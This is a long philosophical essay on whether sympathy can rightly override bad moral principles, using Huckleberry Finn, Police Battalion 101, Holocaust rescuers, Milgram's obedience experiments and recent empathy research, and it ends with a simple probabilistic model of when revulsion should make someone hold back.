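Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, studied many of the same records and thought most of the killers believed in what they were doing. He and Browning argued about it at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum in 1996, in a symposium published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate*. According to Goldhagen, a form of antisemitism that called for the elimination of the Jews was common sense in Germany long before Hitler, and the policemen killed because they thought it just and necessary. He cites a member of the battalion who said so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. Another remembered that photographs of the battalion's operations hung on a wall and anyone could order copies.

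Goldhagen also describes a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. On the second day, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over the following weeks the guards still killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish prisoners, so they cannot have killed merely because someone told them to.

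Browning thinks few of the policemen in Battalion 101 had such convictions when they arrived. They had grown up before the Nazis came to power, in one of the least Nazified cities in Germany. Stefan Kühl's *Ordinary Organizations* also notes that only a minority had shown themselves to be committed Nazis before they went to Poland. Browning read the pamphlets and circulars used for the police's political instruction and found nothing designed to prepare men to kill women and children. He grants that years of propaganda had made Jews seem inferior and alien to the policemen. But he thinks most of the men shot, at least on the first day, because it was easier than breaking ranks in front of their comrades.

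On either account, it is hard to find a case like Huck's among the men who stopped. If Goldhagen is right, they did hold a terrible principle, but he attributes their reluctance to squeamishness about blood and gore, which isn't sympathy. If Browning is right, they may well have felt sympathy for the people in front of them, but many had never accepted that those people ought to die.

The philosopher Nick Zangwill, in *Perpetrator Motivation*, thinks both historians infer too much from how the men felt. A rat-catcher can find his work disgusting and still think somebody ought to do it, so Browning's report that the policemen were sickened and depressed does not show that they disapproved of the killing. Nor does Goldhagen's report that they enjoyed it show that they thought it right, since people enjoy many things they think are wrong. Zangwill considers killing in defiance of orders, as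 at Helmbrechts, to be Goldhagen's best evidence.

He also argues that Browning treats obedience too much like a mechanism that works on people from outside. In his view, obeying legitimate authority was one of the policemen's own values. That suggests the men who stopped might have held a bad principle even if they did not hate Jews. They could have thought that a policeman must carry out his orders, or that a decent man doesn't leave his share of an unpleasant job to his friends. Someone who sincerely believed this but gave up his place in the firing squad because he pitied the woman in front of him would meet all three conditions.

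Between 50 and 100 men avoided the shooting, so it would be surprising if none of them fitted this description, but we can't identify one from the surviving testimony. The officer whose reasons we know most about, whom Browning calls Lieutenant Buchmann, clearly does not fit, because his principles and his sympathies agreed. He learned of the plan the night before, said that he could not take part in an action in which unarmed women and children were to be shot, and later made no secret of his disgust. When he explained years later why he had been free to refuse, he mentioned his family's timber business, which meant he did not need a career in the police. He was also the only one to mention that he already knew many Jews.

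The man who met the mother from Kassel comes closer. He had already shot one person, and he seems to have stopped because he discovered that the next was German. Under Nazi doctrine this should have made no difference, because a Jew from Kassel was no more German than a Jew from Józefów. He made the kind of exception that Himmler mocked at Posen. We don't know whether he thought he ought to have kept shooting.

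Many of the men who did kill held back in small ways. At Józefów most of them avoided shooting infants during the round-up, although they had orders to shoot them. On later patrols some did not fire unless a zealous colleague was there to report them. These men were acting on something like sympathy, but it rarely saved anyone. The infants they spared went to the marketplace with their mothers and were later shot in the forest.

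Former policemen had strong reasons to exaggerate their reluctance, so testimony from someone else is valuable. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter for a German police post at Mir, in Belorussia. In the account Browning cited at the symposium, three of the thirteen policemen there never took part in expeditions against Jews, and nobody seemed to bother them about it. Rufeisen had the impression that the policemen regarded these killings as dirty and preferred not to discuss them, but considered fighting partisans a proper military task. So a minority of similar size abstained at Mir too, but Rufeisen could not say what each of the three believed.

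Arpaly thinks that people whose moral or political views are terrible, but who in practice "cannot hurt a fly", are commonplace. A survivor used almost the same words in a letter to Browning. At fifteen he had carried water and polished boots for a company of German police in the town of Auschwitz. He named several of them who he thought could not have hurt a fly, and said that two had been willing to forge papers for him. He wondered whether they had gone on to do what Browning's policemen did. Browning did not know, but guessed that most of them would have killed if told to. Plenty of people are kinder than their opinions when little is at stake, as these policemen were to the boy. It doesn't follow that many of them would resist if their principles or their comrades required them to kill.

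### A rescuer who thought Jews were enemies

Zofia Kossak-Szczucka looks at first like a much better candidate. She was a well-known Polish novelist, a devout Catholic and an antisemite. In August 1942, while the Germans were deporting the Jews of the Warsaw ghetto to the Treblinka extermination camp, her underground Catholic organisation distributed 5,000 copies of her leaflet "Protest!". In it, she told Poles that they had a duty to condemn the murders. She also wrote, "Our feelings towards the Jews have not changed", and called them the political, economic and ideological enemies of Poland.

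She acted on the leaflet. According to the Jewish Historical Institute in Warsaw, she and Wanda Krahelska-Filipowicz led the committee that became Żegota, an underground council that gave varying degrees of help to tens of thousands of Jews. The Polish Righteous website's *120th anniversary of the birth of Zofia Kossak-Szczucka* says she had probably been helping Jews since the second half of 1941. The Germans arrested her in September 1943 and later sent her to Auschwitz.

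She seems to have felt sympathy. In his 2022 study *“Protest!” by Zofia Kossak (1942)*, the literary historian Tomasz Żukowski describes the leaflet's account of the ghetto as emotional and clearly empathetic, and thinks that she was shocked herself. She also did what sympathy favoured, at great risk. The first condition is the difficulty, because her ugly beliefs about Jews did not require her to kill them or let them die. Her religion required her to oppose murder, whoever the victim was. In the extracts that 70 Voices prints in *Whoever Does Not Condemn, Consents*, she writes that anyone who fails to understand this is "not a Catholic and not a Pole".

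So her reasoning favoured rescue. Huck could find no argument for helping Jim, but she had one that she thought every Catholic had to accept. Her case shows that someone can think of a group as enemies and still feel for them and risk her life for them, but it does not show sympathy overriding a principle.

It's hard to say how much her sympathy motivated the leaflet. Żukowski notices that its two halves hardly fit together. The first dwells on the suffering of the Jews, while the second complains that Jews hate Poles and blame Poles for their misfortune. He thinks she was also worried about Poland's reputation and about what the killings were doing to Poles. An article in her organisation's monthly that May, which he takes to express her views, reported that local people in several towns had volunteered to take part in massacres. It said that God was acting justly, but that it would be better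 for those who willingly became instruments of his punishment if they had never been born. Jonathan Edwards thought that the saints would not pity people whom God had condemned. Kossak-Szczucka apparently believed in a divine punishment too, but her religion didn't require her to stop pitying its victims.

The literary critic Jan Błoński drew a much more general lesson from her. He wrote that antisemitic rage in Poland would reach an invisible boundary, where the hand already made into a fist would drop. If that were true, a whole society would have behaved rather like Huck when he faced the slave hunters. Żukowski replies that research over the past twenty years has shown it to be false, and the article from May 1942 suggests that Kossak-Szczucka knew this at the time. Some people who shared her prejudices helped Jews, and others helped to kill them.

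Nechama Tec, a sociologist who had survived the war in Poland by passing as a Christian, looked for antisemites who had rescued Jews. In *When Light Pierced the Darkness* (1986), she described a few but concluded that they were rare.

### What moved other rescuers?

The largest study of rescuers also suggests that sympathy was only one of several motives. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner and their colleagues interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe and 126 who had not. They sorted the rescuers by what had first led them to help:

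| What first led them to help | Share of rescuers |
|---|---|
| The expectations of a group or authority they respected, such as a church or a resistance network | 52% |
| A direct response to someone's distress | 37% |
| Their own principles of justice or care | 11% |

Of the rescuers, 37 percent said they began because they saw or heard about somebody in trouble, and only about one in nine started from a principle of their own. This supports the idea that people often do good without reasoning their way to it. But the Oliners did not ask whether rescuers had acted against their principles, and there is little reason to think that many of the 37 percent had, since a person can help a frightened stranger without consulting her principles and still have good ones. The interviews also took place about forty years later, so rescuers may have remembered their motives as simpler than they were.

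The 52 percent figure is uncomfortable beside Browning's findings, because many rescuers started helping when people they respected expected them to, and many of the policemen at Józefów shot for much the same reason. Caring about what one's group expects can evidently lead to rescue or to murder, depending on the group.

Arpaly and Schroeder's example of a real rescuer is Oskar Schindler, the German businessman who saved more than a thousand Jews by employing them in his factories. In their account, which relies on Steven Spielberg's film *Schindler's List*, Schindler sets out to make as much money as he can from the war, and his conscious convictions remain those of a cynical capitalist until late in the story. When he loses money to save people he supposedly doesn't care about, he treats it as weakness of will, or makes excuses afterwards as someone might for breaking a diet.

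Even if the film were accurate, Schindler would not have a bad morality in Bennett's sense, because wanting to get rich is not a moral principle. Someone who gives up profits to save lives is usually just overcoming greed. Schindler could still be an inverse akratic if he thought it best, all things considered, to look after his money, but he would be a poor match for Huck, who thinks he is sinning.

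Holton thinks that the real Schindler was not akratic. He draws on Thomas Keneally's 1982 book, the basis for Spielberg's film. Its publisher sold it as a novel, but Keneally researched it carefully and interviewed many of the people who had worked for Schindler. According to Keneally, Schindler felt a "fundamental disgust" when he saw the SS raid the Jewish quarter of Kraków in December 1939, before he bought his factory there. Holton concludes that Schindler was self-centred and fond of pleasure, but always saw the rescues as what morality required.

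"Always" is probably too strong. Schindler's workers could tell Keneally what Schindler had done and said, but they knew less about what he thought in 1939, and a writer telling a story about a man's conscience has to fill in some of it. Still, Arpaly and Schroeder would need evidence that Schindler thought he ought to leave his workers to die, and a film that Holton interprets differently isn't enough. Schindler fails the first condition more clearly than any of the policemen.

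### Bringing the victim closer

We can rarely learn from historical records what would have happened if a victim had been further away, but an experimenter can vary the distance. In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited people for what he told them was a study of memory. An experimenter asked each participant to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on.

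In one series Milgram moved the learner closer in four steps, with 40 participants at each:

| Where the learner was | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, where he pounded on the wall at 300 volts | 26 (65%) |
| In another room, but the participant could hear him complain and scream | 25 (62.5%) |
| In the same room, close to the participant | 16 (40%) |
| In the same room, and the participant had to force his hand onto a metal plate | 12 (30%) |

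Participants were almost as likely to go to the end when they heard the learner's voice as when they only heard him pound on the wall. Many fewer did so when they could also see him. In pilot studies in which the learner did not protest at all, nearly everybody went to the end.

Sympathy is the obvious explanation, but Milgram also considered others. When the learner is in the room, the participant may feel ashamed because the learner can watch him. He may also find it harder to ignore the connection between pressing a switch and hurting somebody. Either could make him stop even if he felt no sorrier for the learner.

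In a version that Milgram never published, twenty participants each brought a friend, neighbour or relative, who secretly agreed to play the learner. Only three (15 percent) continued to 450 volts, although the learner was in another room. Knowing the learner seems to have restrained participants more than having to hold a stranger's hand on the plate. But the group was small, and participants may also have been thinking about what the learner would say to them afterwards.

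Later researchers have found serious problems with Milgram's data. Gina Perry, who listened to the recordings for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often left his script and pressed people much harder to continue than Milgram had reported. Many participants also said they had doubted whether the shocks were real. In 2020 Perry and three colleagues published an analysis by Milgram's assistant that Milgram had left out of his reports. It found that in most conditions, participants who fully believed the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks than those who had doubts.

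This makes the participants look better, since some of those who went to the end thought nobody was getting hurt. It also complicates the results on distance. Some people may have stopped in the closer conditions because seeing the learner convinced them that his pain was real, and not because being near him made them care about it more.

The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher question Milgram's explanation of why people obeyed. Milgram thought that participants had handed responsibility over to the experimenter and saw themselves as instruments of his will. In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), Haslam and Reicher argue that participants continued because they believed in the scientific cause and wanted to help the experimenter. As evidence, they cite how people responded to the prompts he gave when they hesitated. His milder prompts told them that the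 experiment required them to continue. The last one, that they had no other choice, was the most like an order, and people tended to refuse when they heard it. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the study in the 2000s, nobody who received that last prompt continued.

If Haslam and Reicher are right, the experiment is closer to Huck's situation than it first seems. A participant who thinks science matters enough to justify hurting a man has a principle that favours cruelty, while the man's screams make him want to stop. But most people who value science don't hold a bad morality. The participants had misjudged what science could justify, and many of those who stopped seem to have realised this. One engineer, told by the experimenter that he had no choice, replied that he did, and that he had come of his own free will. He had changed his mind about what he ought to do. Someone like Huck would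 have stopped while still thinking he was letting science down. We can't tell from Milgram's figures how many people, if any, did that.

### How often, and when?

None of these candidates clearly meets all three conditions, so the complete pattern is probably rare. It would also leave little evidence. A policeman who pitied a woman in 1942 but thought he was failing in his duty would have had good reason by 1965 to say he had known all along that it was murder, and he might have come to believe this himself. The policemen's testimony is therefore compatible with Holton's view that moral blindsight is rare, but can't confirm it.

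In a looser but well-documented pattern, people who have stated no objection to a cruel act, and who may think they ought to carry it out, often find when the moment comes that they can't. Such people were a minority at Józefów (perhaps one in five or fewer of Battalion 101) and at Mir (three of thirteen). They were a majority in Milgram's two conditions where the learner was physically closest, though his participants risked nothing by stopping and had heard no propaganda against the learner.

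Sympathy seems more likely to override bad principles when the victim is near. Browning thinks direct contact with the killing at Józefów clearly increased the number of men who would no longer take part, much as closeness to the victim increased refusals in Milgram's experiments. Knowing the victim probably helps too, judging by Milgram's twenty pairs and Buchmann's remark about the Jews he knew, though Buchmann never accepted the killing.

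A permitted way out also helps people refuse, especially once someone else has taken it. The ten or twelve men at Józefów stepped forward only after the first man had done so and Trapp had protected him. Browning reports that in one of Milgram's experiments, 90 percent of the real participants refused to go on after actors posing as fellow participants did. Huck had all of these advantages, since Jim was a friend only fifty yards away and the slave hunters' fear of smallpox gave Huck an easy way to get rid of them.

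But Trapp's offer saved no one in Józefów, because enough men stayed to kill everybody the battalion had orders to kill. The effect of being near the victims also wore off. Those who shot all day found later massacres much easier, and many of them drank heavily. After that, the battalion more often forced Jews onto trains to Treblinka, where other people killed them out of sight. Thirty years later, the men still spoke with horror about the forest at Józefów, but when they spoke about the trains, they usually said that they had only been in the police cordon.

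## How far should sympathy be trusted against a principle?

At the end of his paper, Bennett advises people to keep their principles open to pressure from their sympathies, but not to give those sympathies "a blank cheque in advance". This advice doesn't settle how much a feeling should count when it conflicts with a principle. It also works only if the feeling is independent enough of the principle to correct it.

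### Bennett's advice

After the slave hunters leave, Huck can think of only two ways to live, by the principles he learned in Missouri or by none. Bennett thinks Huck overlooks a better way, which is to live by principles while keeping ultimate control over their content.

Bennett expects Huck's decision to do whatever comes handiest to have good results, because the morality he is giving up is cruel and his sympathies are kind. But sympathy comes and goes. Someone who is angry, depressed or preoccupied with their own troubles may feel nothing for a person they would have pitied the day before, and a principle can stop them from treating that person badly until the mood passes. So even people who think feelings should ultimately decide how to act can value a good principle, because it reflects what they feel at their best.

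Sympathy can in turn change a principle. Bennett's example is the English poet Wilfred Owen, who began as an enthusiastic soldier in the First World War and became, in Bennett's view, virtually a pacifist. In "Dulce et Decorum Est", Owen describes a man who doesn't get his gas mask on in time, and the wagon that carries him off as he chokes. Owen says that nobody who had walked behind that wagon would go on telling children the "old lie", from the Roman poet Horace, that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett thinks experiences like this can make a person unable to go on holding a principle.

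Owen still went back to the front in 1918, partly to help the men he would be leading, as he told his mother. He died there a week before the armistice. He had stopped believing that dying in war was glorious, but he did not conclude that he should refuse to fight. Sympathy can evidently change what someone believes without determining how they act.

Bennett also gives an example in which sympathy ought to lose. He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw ghastly things in that war would have been right not to let them turn him into a pacifist. The dying are just as pitiful in one war as in another, so the strength of the soldier's pity can't explain why it should change his principles in the first case and not in the second. The difference is more likely that the case for fighting Hitler rested on what would happen to other people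 if he won, whereas Horace's line offers no such reason. A soldier could fully recognise the suffering the war caused and still think it worth fighting. But this way of judging a principle is only as reliable as the beliefs about the facts behind it, since Himmler also said that he was saving the sons of German mothers.

We can easily say that Huck, Himmler, Edwards and Horace should have let sympathy put pressure on their principles, because we already think those principles are bad. We can't say that about our own principles, because nobody can coherently call a principle bad while sincerely accepting it, just as nobody can coherently say that they believe something false. Bennett responds by being modest about his morality as a whole. He accepts every principle in it, but he is sure that it could change in ways he would be glad of afterwards. A historian can similarly stand by each sentence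 in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake.

This gives Bennett a reason to keep his sympathies sharp, but no way to know which principle to doubt. When one of his own principles conflicts with his sympathy, he will think, as Huck did in the canoe, that his duty is plain and his soft heart is getting in the way.

John Harris (1977), in *Principles, Sympathy and Doing What's Right*, replied to this part of Bennett's paper. He compared his point to Joseph Butler's argument, in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), that wanting something is different from wanting the pleasure of getting it. A hungry man wants food, and he enjoys eating only because he wanted the food. Likewise, pity is directed at the person who is suffering, not at the discomfort of the person who feels pity.

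Butler's distinction separates two things that "checking principles against sympathies" could mean. Huck could reject a principle because following it makes him feel sick, or because of what it would do to Jim. If the sickness were his reason, a pill that settled his stomach would remove his reason for rejecting the principle. Bennett's advice is much more plausible on the second reading, where the feeling draws attention to something about the victim that the principle leaves out. Owen's poem works this way. It makes the reader picture what gas does to a man's lungs, which people who quoted Horace at home may never have considered.

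Harris also refers readers to Bernard Williams's 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most welfare. Williams imagines a traveller who finds twenty captives about to be executed. The captain offers to free nineteen if the traveller shoots the other one himself, but if he refuses, all twenty will die. A utilitarian may tell the traveller that his horror at pulling the trigger is mere squeamishness. Williams replies that such feelings are part of how people see what matters, so someone who treats them as a nuisance loses touch with his own values. He still thought the traveller should probably shoot, which is close to Bennett's view that sympathy should influence our decisions without always determining them.

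### What the town had done to Huck's sympathies

Clarke thinks Huck is a poor example of sympathy correcting bad principles, because those principles had already shaped what he felt. When we feel for someone, we usually also feel for the people close to them, since we know they suffer together. Yet when Jim talks about getting his wife and children out of slavery, Huck expresses no sympathy for them and instead feels sorry for their owner, a stranger who might lose his property. Clarke thinks Huck would probably have felt for the family if they had been white. Because he felt for the owner instead, his sympathy, like his conscience, inclined him to turn Jim in.

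A small experiment suggests that sympathy for the person responsible for an unfair act can make the act seem less unfair, even without a theory that excuses that person. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* reports how 27 people judged a 90–10 division with and without being led to feel concern for the person responsible. With that concern, their average rating of the division's fairness rose from 1.15 to 2.16, and their average moral outrage fell from 6.30 to 4.94.

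Clarke's main evidence comes from chapters 33 to 43, which literary scholars call "the evasion". Jim is a prisoner in a cabin on the Phelps farm, and Huck and Tom Sawyer soon realise they could free him easily. Tom wants an escape like the ones in his favourite romances, so they drag it out for three weeks. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which nearly mashes his teeth when he bites it, and Huck is pleased with how well this works. They fill the cabin with spiders, snakes and rats, which bite Jim and keep him awake. Tom considers sawing off Jim's leg and says he would like to keep the game going for eighty years.

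Tom also sends anonymous letters warning of the escape, which bring out fifteen armed farmers. The farmers shoot Tom in the calf, and they recapture Jim because he has stayed with Tom instead of running. Some of them want to hang Jim, but instead they hit him now and then, chain his hands and legs, and put him on bread and water. Tom then reveals that Jim has been free all along, because Miss Watson died two months earlier and freed him in her will. Huck does not condemn Tom for hiding this. He is relieved, because Tom's knowledge that Jim was free explains why a boy with Tom's upbringing would help him escape.

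Huck raises practical objections to some of Tom's plans, but he never seems to notice that they are torturing his friend Jim. Whatever kept him from betraying Jim earlier, and later made him tear up the letter to Miss Watson, does not keep him from going along with Tom.

### White inside

When Jim stays with the wounded Tom, Huck calls him "white inside", and Clarke thinks this remark explains a lot. For months Huck has noticed that Jim doesn't behave as his town says Black people behave. Earlier, he hears Jim grieving for his wife and children and decides that Jim cares for his family as much as white people do for theirs, though this doesn't seem natural to him. Each discovery gives Huck a reason to doubt what he has learned about Black people. Deciding that Jim is white inside lets Huck accept what he has noticed about him and keep his old beliefs about other Black people.

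Clarke compares this with apartheid South Africa, which classed some foreign visitors of other races as "honorary whites", and with Pino, a racist character in Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing*, who admires several famous Black people and says they are more than black. Himmler worried that if every German protected one decent Jew, there would be nobody left to deport. Huck's case shows that this need not follow, because a person can make an exception for someone they know and think no better of the rest of the group.

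Clarke therefore doubts Arpaly's view that Huck saw Jim as a person in chapter 16. Huck may only have sensed that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves, and in particular that he did not deserve hard labour far from his family. This would explain the lie to the slave hunters equally well. It would also help to explain why Huck could later mistreat Jim and why Huck never objects to slavery.

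Not everyone who feels for one member of a group treats that person as an exception. *Empathy and Attitudes* (Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues, 1997) reports that participants who were led to feel empathy for a young woman with AIDS or a homeless man then had more positive attitudes towards people with AIDS or homeless people in general. But unlike Huck, these participants had not grown up in a town whose wealth and self-respect depended on despising the group, so he would have had to give up much more to change his view of the group as a whole.

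Clarke also overstates how narrow Huck's sympathies are. In chapter 27, the two swindlers sell a household's slaves, sending a mother down the river and her two sons up it. Huck says he could not have stood their crying and would have exposed the swindlers if he hadn't known the sale was invalid and the slaves would soon be home. The white girls of the house were crying too, so some of his pity may have been for them. Still, he seems to have felt something for slaves other than Jim, and it nearly moved him to act.

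### Would thinking have helped?

According to Clarke, Huck's real mistake is his decision at the end of chapter 16 to stop thinking about right and wrong. Readers usually start to like him at this point for following his heart. But once he has given up on moral questions, he has no way to discover that tormenting Jim is wrong, or that selling anybody is wrong for the same reason that selling Jim is.

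Unlike Bennett, Clarke also thinks Huck had plenty of chances to imagine a morality in which slavery was wrong. Abolitionists from Illinois crossed the river to hand out pamphlets and help slaves escape. Huck knew what an abolitionist was and that some states were free, and he had heard his father rage about a Black man from Ohio who was allowed to vote. He could have asked why some people in his own country thought slavery was wrong, or checked whether other Black people were like Jim. Clarke blames him only for never asking whether slavery was wrong, not for failing to reach the right answer.

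One difficulty with this diagnosis is that whenever Huck thinks hard about his duty, he decides to betray Jim. A boy who started from the same beliefs and thought more might have turned in runaway slaves more reliably. Clarke can reply that Huck only asked what his principles required, never whether they were right. He admits that asking whether they were right would not have guaranteed a better answer, but Huck had almost no chance of finding one without asking.

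Clarke and Bennett are closer on this point than Clarke suggests. Bennett says Huck's basic trouble is that he cannot or will not engage in abstract thought of any kind, and regrets that Huck never considers revising his morality. Both want Huck to think about his principles in light of what he has learned on the raft. They disagree about how much his feelings could have contributed to that thinking, given where those feelings came from.

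### Is the evasion fair evidence?

Many readers dislike the last part of the novel, set at the Phelps farm, and would rather not judge Huck by it. In 1953 the critic Leo Marx argued that taking these events seriously means making light of the whole journey down the river. Scholars who defend the ending often read it as an allegory of how southern states, in the two decades before Twain finished the book, took away much of the freedom that former slaves had gained, first through the Black Codes and then through the Jim Crow laws. In the story, Tom keeps a legally free man locked up for his own amusement, and the well-meaning Huck goes along with him.

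Clarke accepts this reading, but it gives Bennett a reply. If Twain wanted to portray decent white people who acquiesced in injustice, he needed Huck to acquiesce, whether or not the boy who tore up the letter would really have done so. We then can't treat Huck's behaviour in the evasion as evidence about what happens to a sympathetic person, because the allegory may have required him to act out of character.

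The reply has some force, but the allegory works only if readers can believe that kind people go along with cruelty when a confident friend is in charge. Huck admires Tom, who is better educated and always has a precedent from a book. Many of Milgram's participants kept giving a stranger what they had been told were electric shocks, for an experimenter they had just met. Huck also thinks he is helping Jim to escape, which makes it easier to overlook what he is doing to Jim in the meantime.

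In any case, the reply doesn't answer Clarke's first point, because Huck pities the slave owner in chapter 16, during the episode that Bennett uses to show what sympathy can do. The evasion also supports Bennett's own warning that people need principles for the times when their sympathies lapse. Huck's sympathies lapse there, and he has no principles that would protect Jim.

### One child on a waiting list

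Sympathy can also lead people astray when their principles are good. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, relies on "Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism" (Batson et al., 1995). In that paper's first experiment, participants acted as supervisors and decided which of two workers would get the better task. Some learned that one worker was having a hard time, and the researchers encouraged some of these participants to feel for that worker. Participants who had not been led to feel empathy mostly chose fairly. Those who had were significantly more likely to give the better task to the worker they felt for.

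In the second experiment, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for help that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. The researchers told some participants to imagine how she felt and others to listen objectively. Then they offered everyone the chance to move her ahead of children who had a stronger claim because they were sicker or had been waiting longer. Of those who imagined her feelings, 73 percent moved her up, compared with 33 percent of those who listened objectively.

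In the first experiment, participants who favoured the worker they sympathised with agreed with everyone else that this was less fair and less moral, and did not change their principles to justify it. Like Huck, they let sympathy for one person override a principle they held, but their principle was a good one. They resemble the mother in Bennett's example, who holds on to her frightened child while the doctor waits.

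How much sympathy increases generosity may depend heavily on the situation. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* reports that people gave more than 70 percent of their money to someone they had seen suffering, but otherwise tended to divide it equally. By contrast, *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that in a similar game, also with real money, asking people to take the recipient's perspective made no difference. Trying to imagine someone's feelings may not make people much more generous unless that person is visibly in trouble.

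The experiment with Sheri was also one-sided by design. Participants heard her speak but knew the other children at most as names ahead of hers. Their sympathy may have been unfair because they had only one child to sympathize with. Sheri's case therefore differs from Huck's, in which the principle itself excluded someone's suffering.

### Would people do better without empathy?

Prinz suggests that we might do best to get rid of empathy. He argues that people feel more of it for those who are nearby, attractive or similar to them. In one brain-imaging study he cites, white and Chinese participants responded more strongly to the pain of people of their own race. People also find it hard to feel anything for large numbers of victims, and Prinz compares relying on empathy to watering one smouldering tree while the forest burns. Empathy is also easy to manipulate. Jurors give harsher sentences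 when victims are visibly upset, although how well someone displays distress may have little to do with how badly they were hurt.

The psychologist Paul Bloom similarly argues that empathy is "a poor guide" for people who want to do good, and recommends compassion instead, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*. By empathy he means putting oneself in another person's place and feeling their pain, and by compassion he means a more distant kindness and concern. He thinks people can have one without the other, so a good doctor can care about a patient in agony without feeling the patient's pain.

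This distinction protects Bennett less than it first seems to, because the experiments do not cleanly separate concern from empathy. His "sympathy" covers pity and concern as well as shared pain. Bloom and Prinz both prefer concern to empathy, and Prinz suggests that concern depends less on closeness and similarity. But Batson and colleagues defined empathy in 1995 as an emotional response focused on another person's welfare, and Prinz acknowledges in *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2011) that "concern" might be a better name for this. Batson likewise says in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that he means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. So the participants who moved Sheri up the list probably felt the concern that Prinz and Bloom recommend.

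Persson and Savulescu (2017) press this objection further in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, arguing that compassion and concern are biased in the same ways as empathy. They suspect this is because both depend on empathy, which they would rather reform than remove. People often imagine someone else's pain automatically, but they can also do it on purpose. Someone who is repelled by a dirty or disfigured stranger can reflect that this doesn't make the stranger's pain matter less, and then try to imagine that pain. Persson and Savulescu compare this to the case of a smoker who hardly worries about getting cancer in thirty years. The smoker should try to picture the cancer more vividly, and would be foolish to stop caring about the future altogether just because he cares about some parts of it more than others.

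Antti Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, also answers Prinz by appealing to empathy that people have learned to regulate. Bloom himself comes close to agreeing. In a passage Persson and Savulescu quote, he imagines designing a child and says he would be wary of leaving empathy out, but would make sure reason could direct and override it.

Prinz wants people to respond with outrage to types of action, such as theft, torture and genocide, and to avoid dwelling on the individual victims. That would have served Huck badly, because his town had taught him to be outraged by stealing slaves. If he had thought about the theft and not about Jim, he would have turned Jim in. Persson and Savulescu point out that children can learn to feel outrage at harmless things, such as working on Sundays. To tell whether outrage is misplaced, we have to ask whether the action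 hurts anyone.

Reflective empathy has a weakness too. It relies on reason to decide whom we ought to imagine, and bad principles can mislead people about that as well as about whom to pity. A reader today can tell herself that skin colour doesn't make suffering matter less, but Huck's reasoning led him to the opposite conclusion. Himmler also practised a kind of directed empathy when he asked an officer to picture German soldiers and their mothers instead of the women digging the ditch.

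Reasoning and feeling can both go wrong, but improving one may not damage the other. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, studied 119 effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, 65 people who had donated organs to strangers, and 176 people from the general population. The effective altruists tended to be better at reasoning, and the donors higher in empathy. On average, the effective altruists gave away about 16 percent of their income and the donors about 10 percent, compared with less than 4 percent for the general population group. Empathy and reasoning each predicted more impartial and effective helping, and people high in both often did best.

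This counts against the idea that people have to suppress their empathy to be fair to strangers. But it is a correlation, and most of these people presumably had decent principles to begin with, so it doesn't show which to trust when someone's feelings and reasoning disagree.

### How much a feeling of revulsion can show

Suppose that someone holds 100 principles and that 10 of them are bad, though she can't tell which. Suppose also that 80 percent of the bad principles revolt her when she follows them, and that 20 percent of the good ones do too, as when the mother has to hand over her screaming child. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured them. She then feels revulsion at 8 bad principles and 18 good ones. So if a principle revolts her, the chance that it is bad rises from 10 percent to 8 in 26, or about 31 percent.

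Now suppose the bad principles have dulled her feelings, as Clarke thinks Huck's town dulled his, so that these principles revolt her in only 30 percent of cases. Her reactions to good principles stay the same.

| | Sharp feelings | Dulled feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Bad principles that revolt her | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Good principles that revolt her | 18 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Chance that a principle is bad if it revolts her | 8 in 26 (31%) | 3 in 21 (14%) |
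| Chance that a principle is bad if it does not | 2 in 74 (3%) | 7 in 79 (9%) |

Sharp feelings triple the chance that a principle is bad, which is a good reason to look again, but more than two-thirds of the principles that revolt her are still good. This fits Bennett's refusal to let sympathy always override principle. Dulled feelings are much weaker evidence, raising the chance only from 10 percent to 14 percent.

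Dulled feelings also provide less reassurance. If a principle doesn't trouble her, she can be fairly confident in it when her feelings are sharp, but when they are dull, her calm lowers the chance that the principle is bad only from 10 percent to 9. The saints in Edwards's heaven feel no pity for the damned, but they could not conclude from their calm that the damned deserve to suffer. People whose feelings have become dull may have no way to tell, since they would need undulled feelings to notice the difference. They might do better to ask the people the principle burdens most, or people who grew up without it.

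### Stopping and harming

A 31 percent chance that a principle is bad is well short of proof, but it may be enough to justify stopping, depending on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that doing something cruel for a bad principle is four times as bad as wrongly holding back from a good one. Then holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the principle is bad is more than one in five. The woman in the example should therefore stop if her feelings are sharp, but go ahead if they are dulled and the chance is only 14 percent. If she goes ahead and the principle is bad, she will do something terrible with a fairly clear conscience.

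Sympathy can also urge people to do harm. Someone who pities a victim may want to attack the man he thinks is responsible. If hurting an innocent man is four times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the would-be attacker needs to be more than 80 percent sure of the man's guilt before acting. Under the same weighting, a feeling strong enough to justify holding back can be far too weak to justify an attack.

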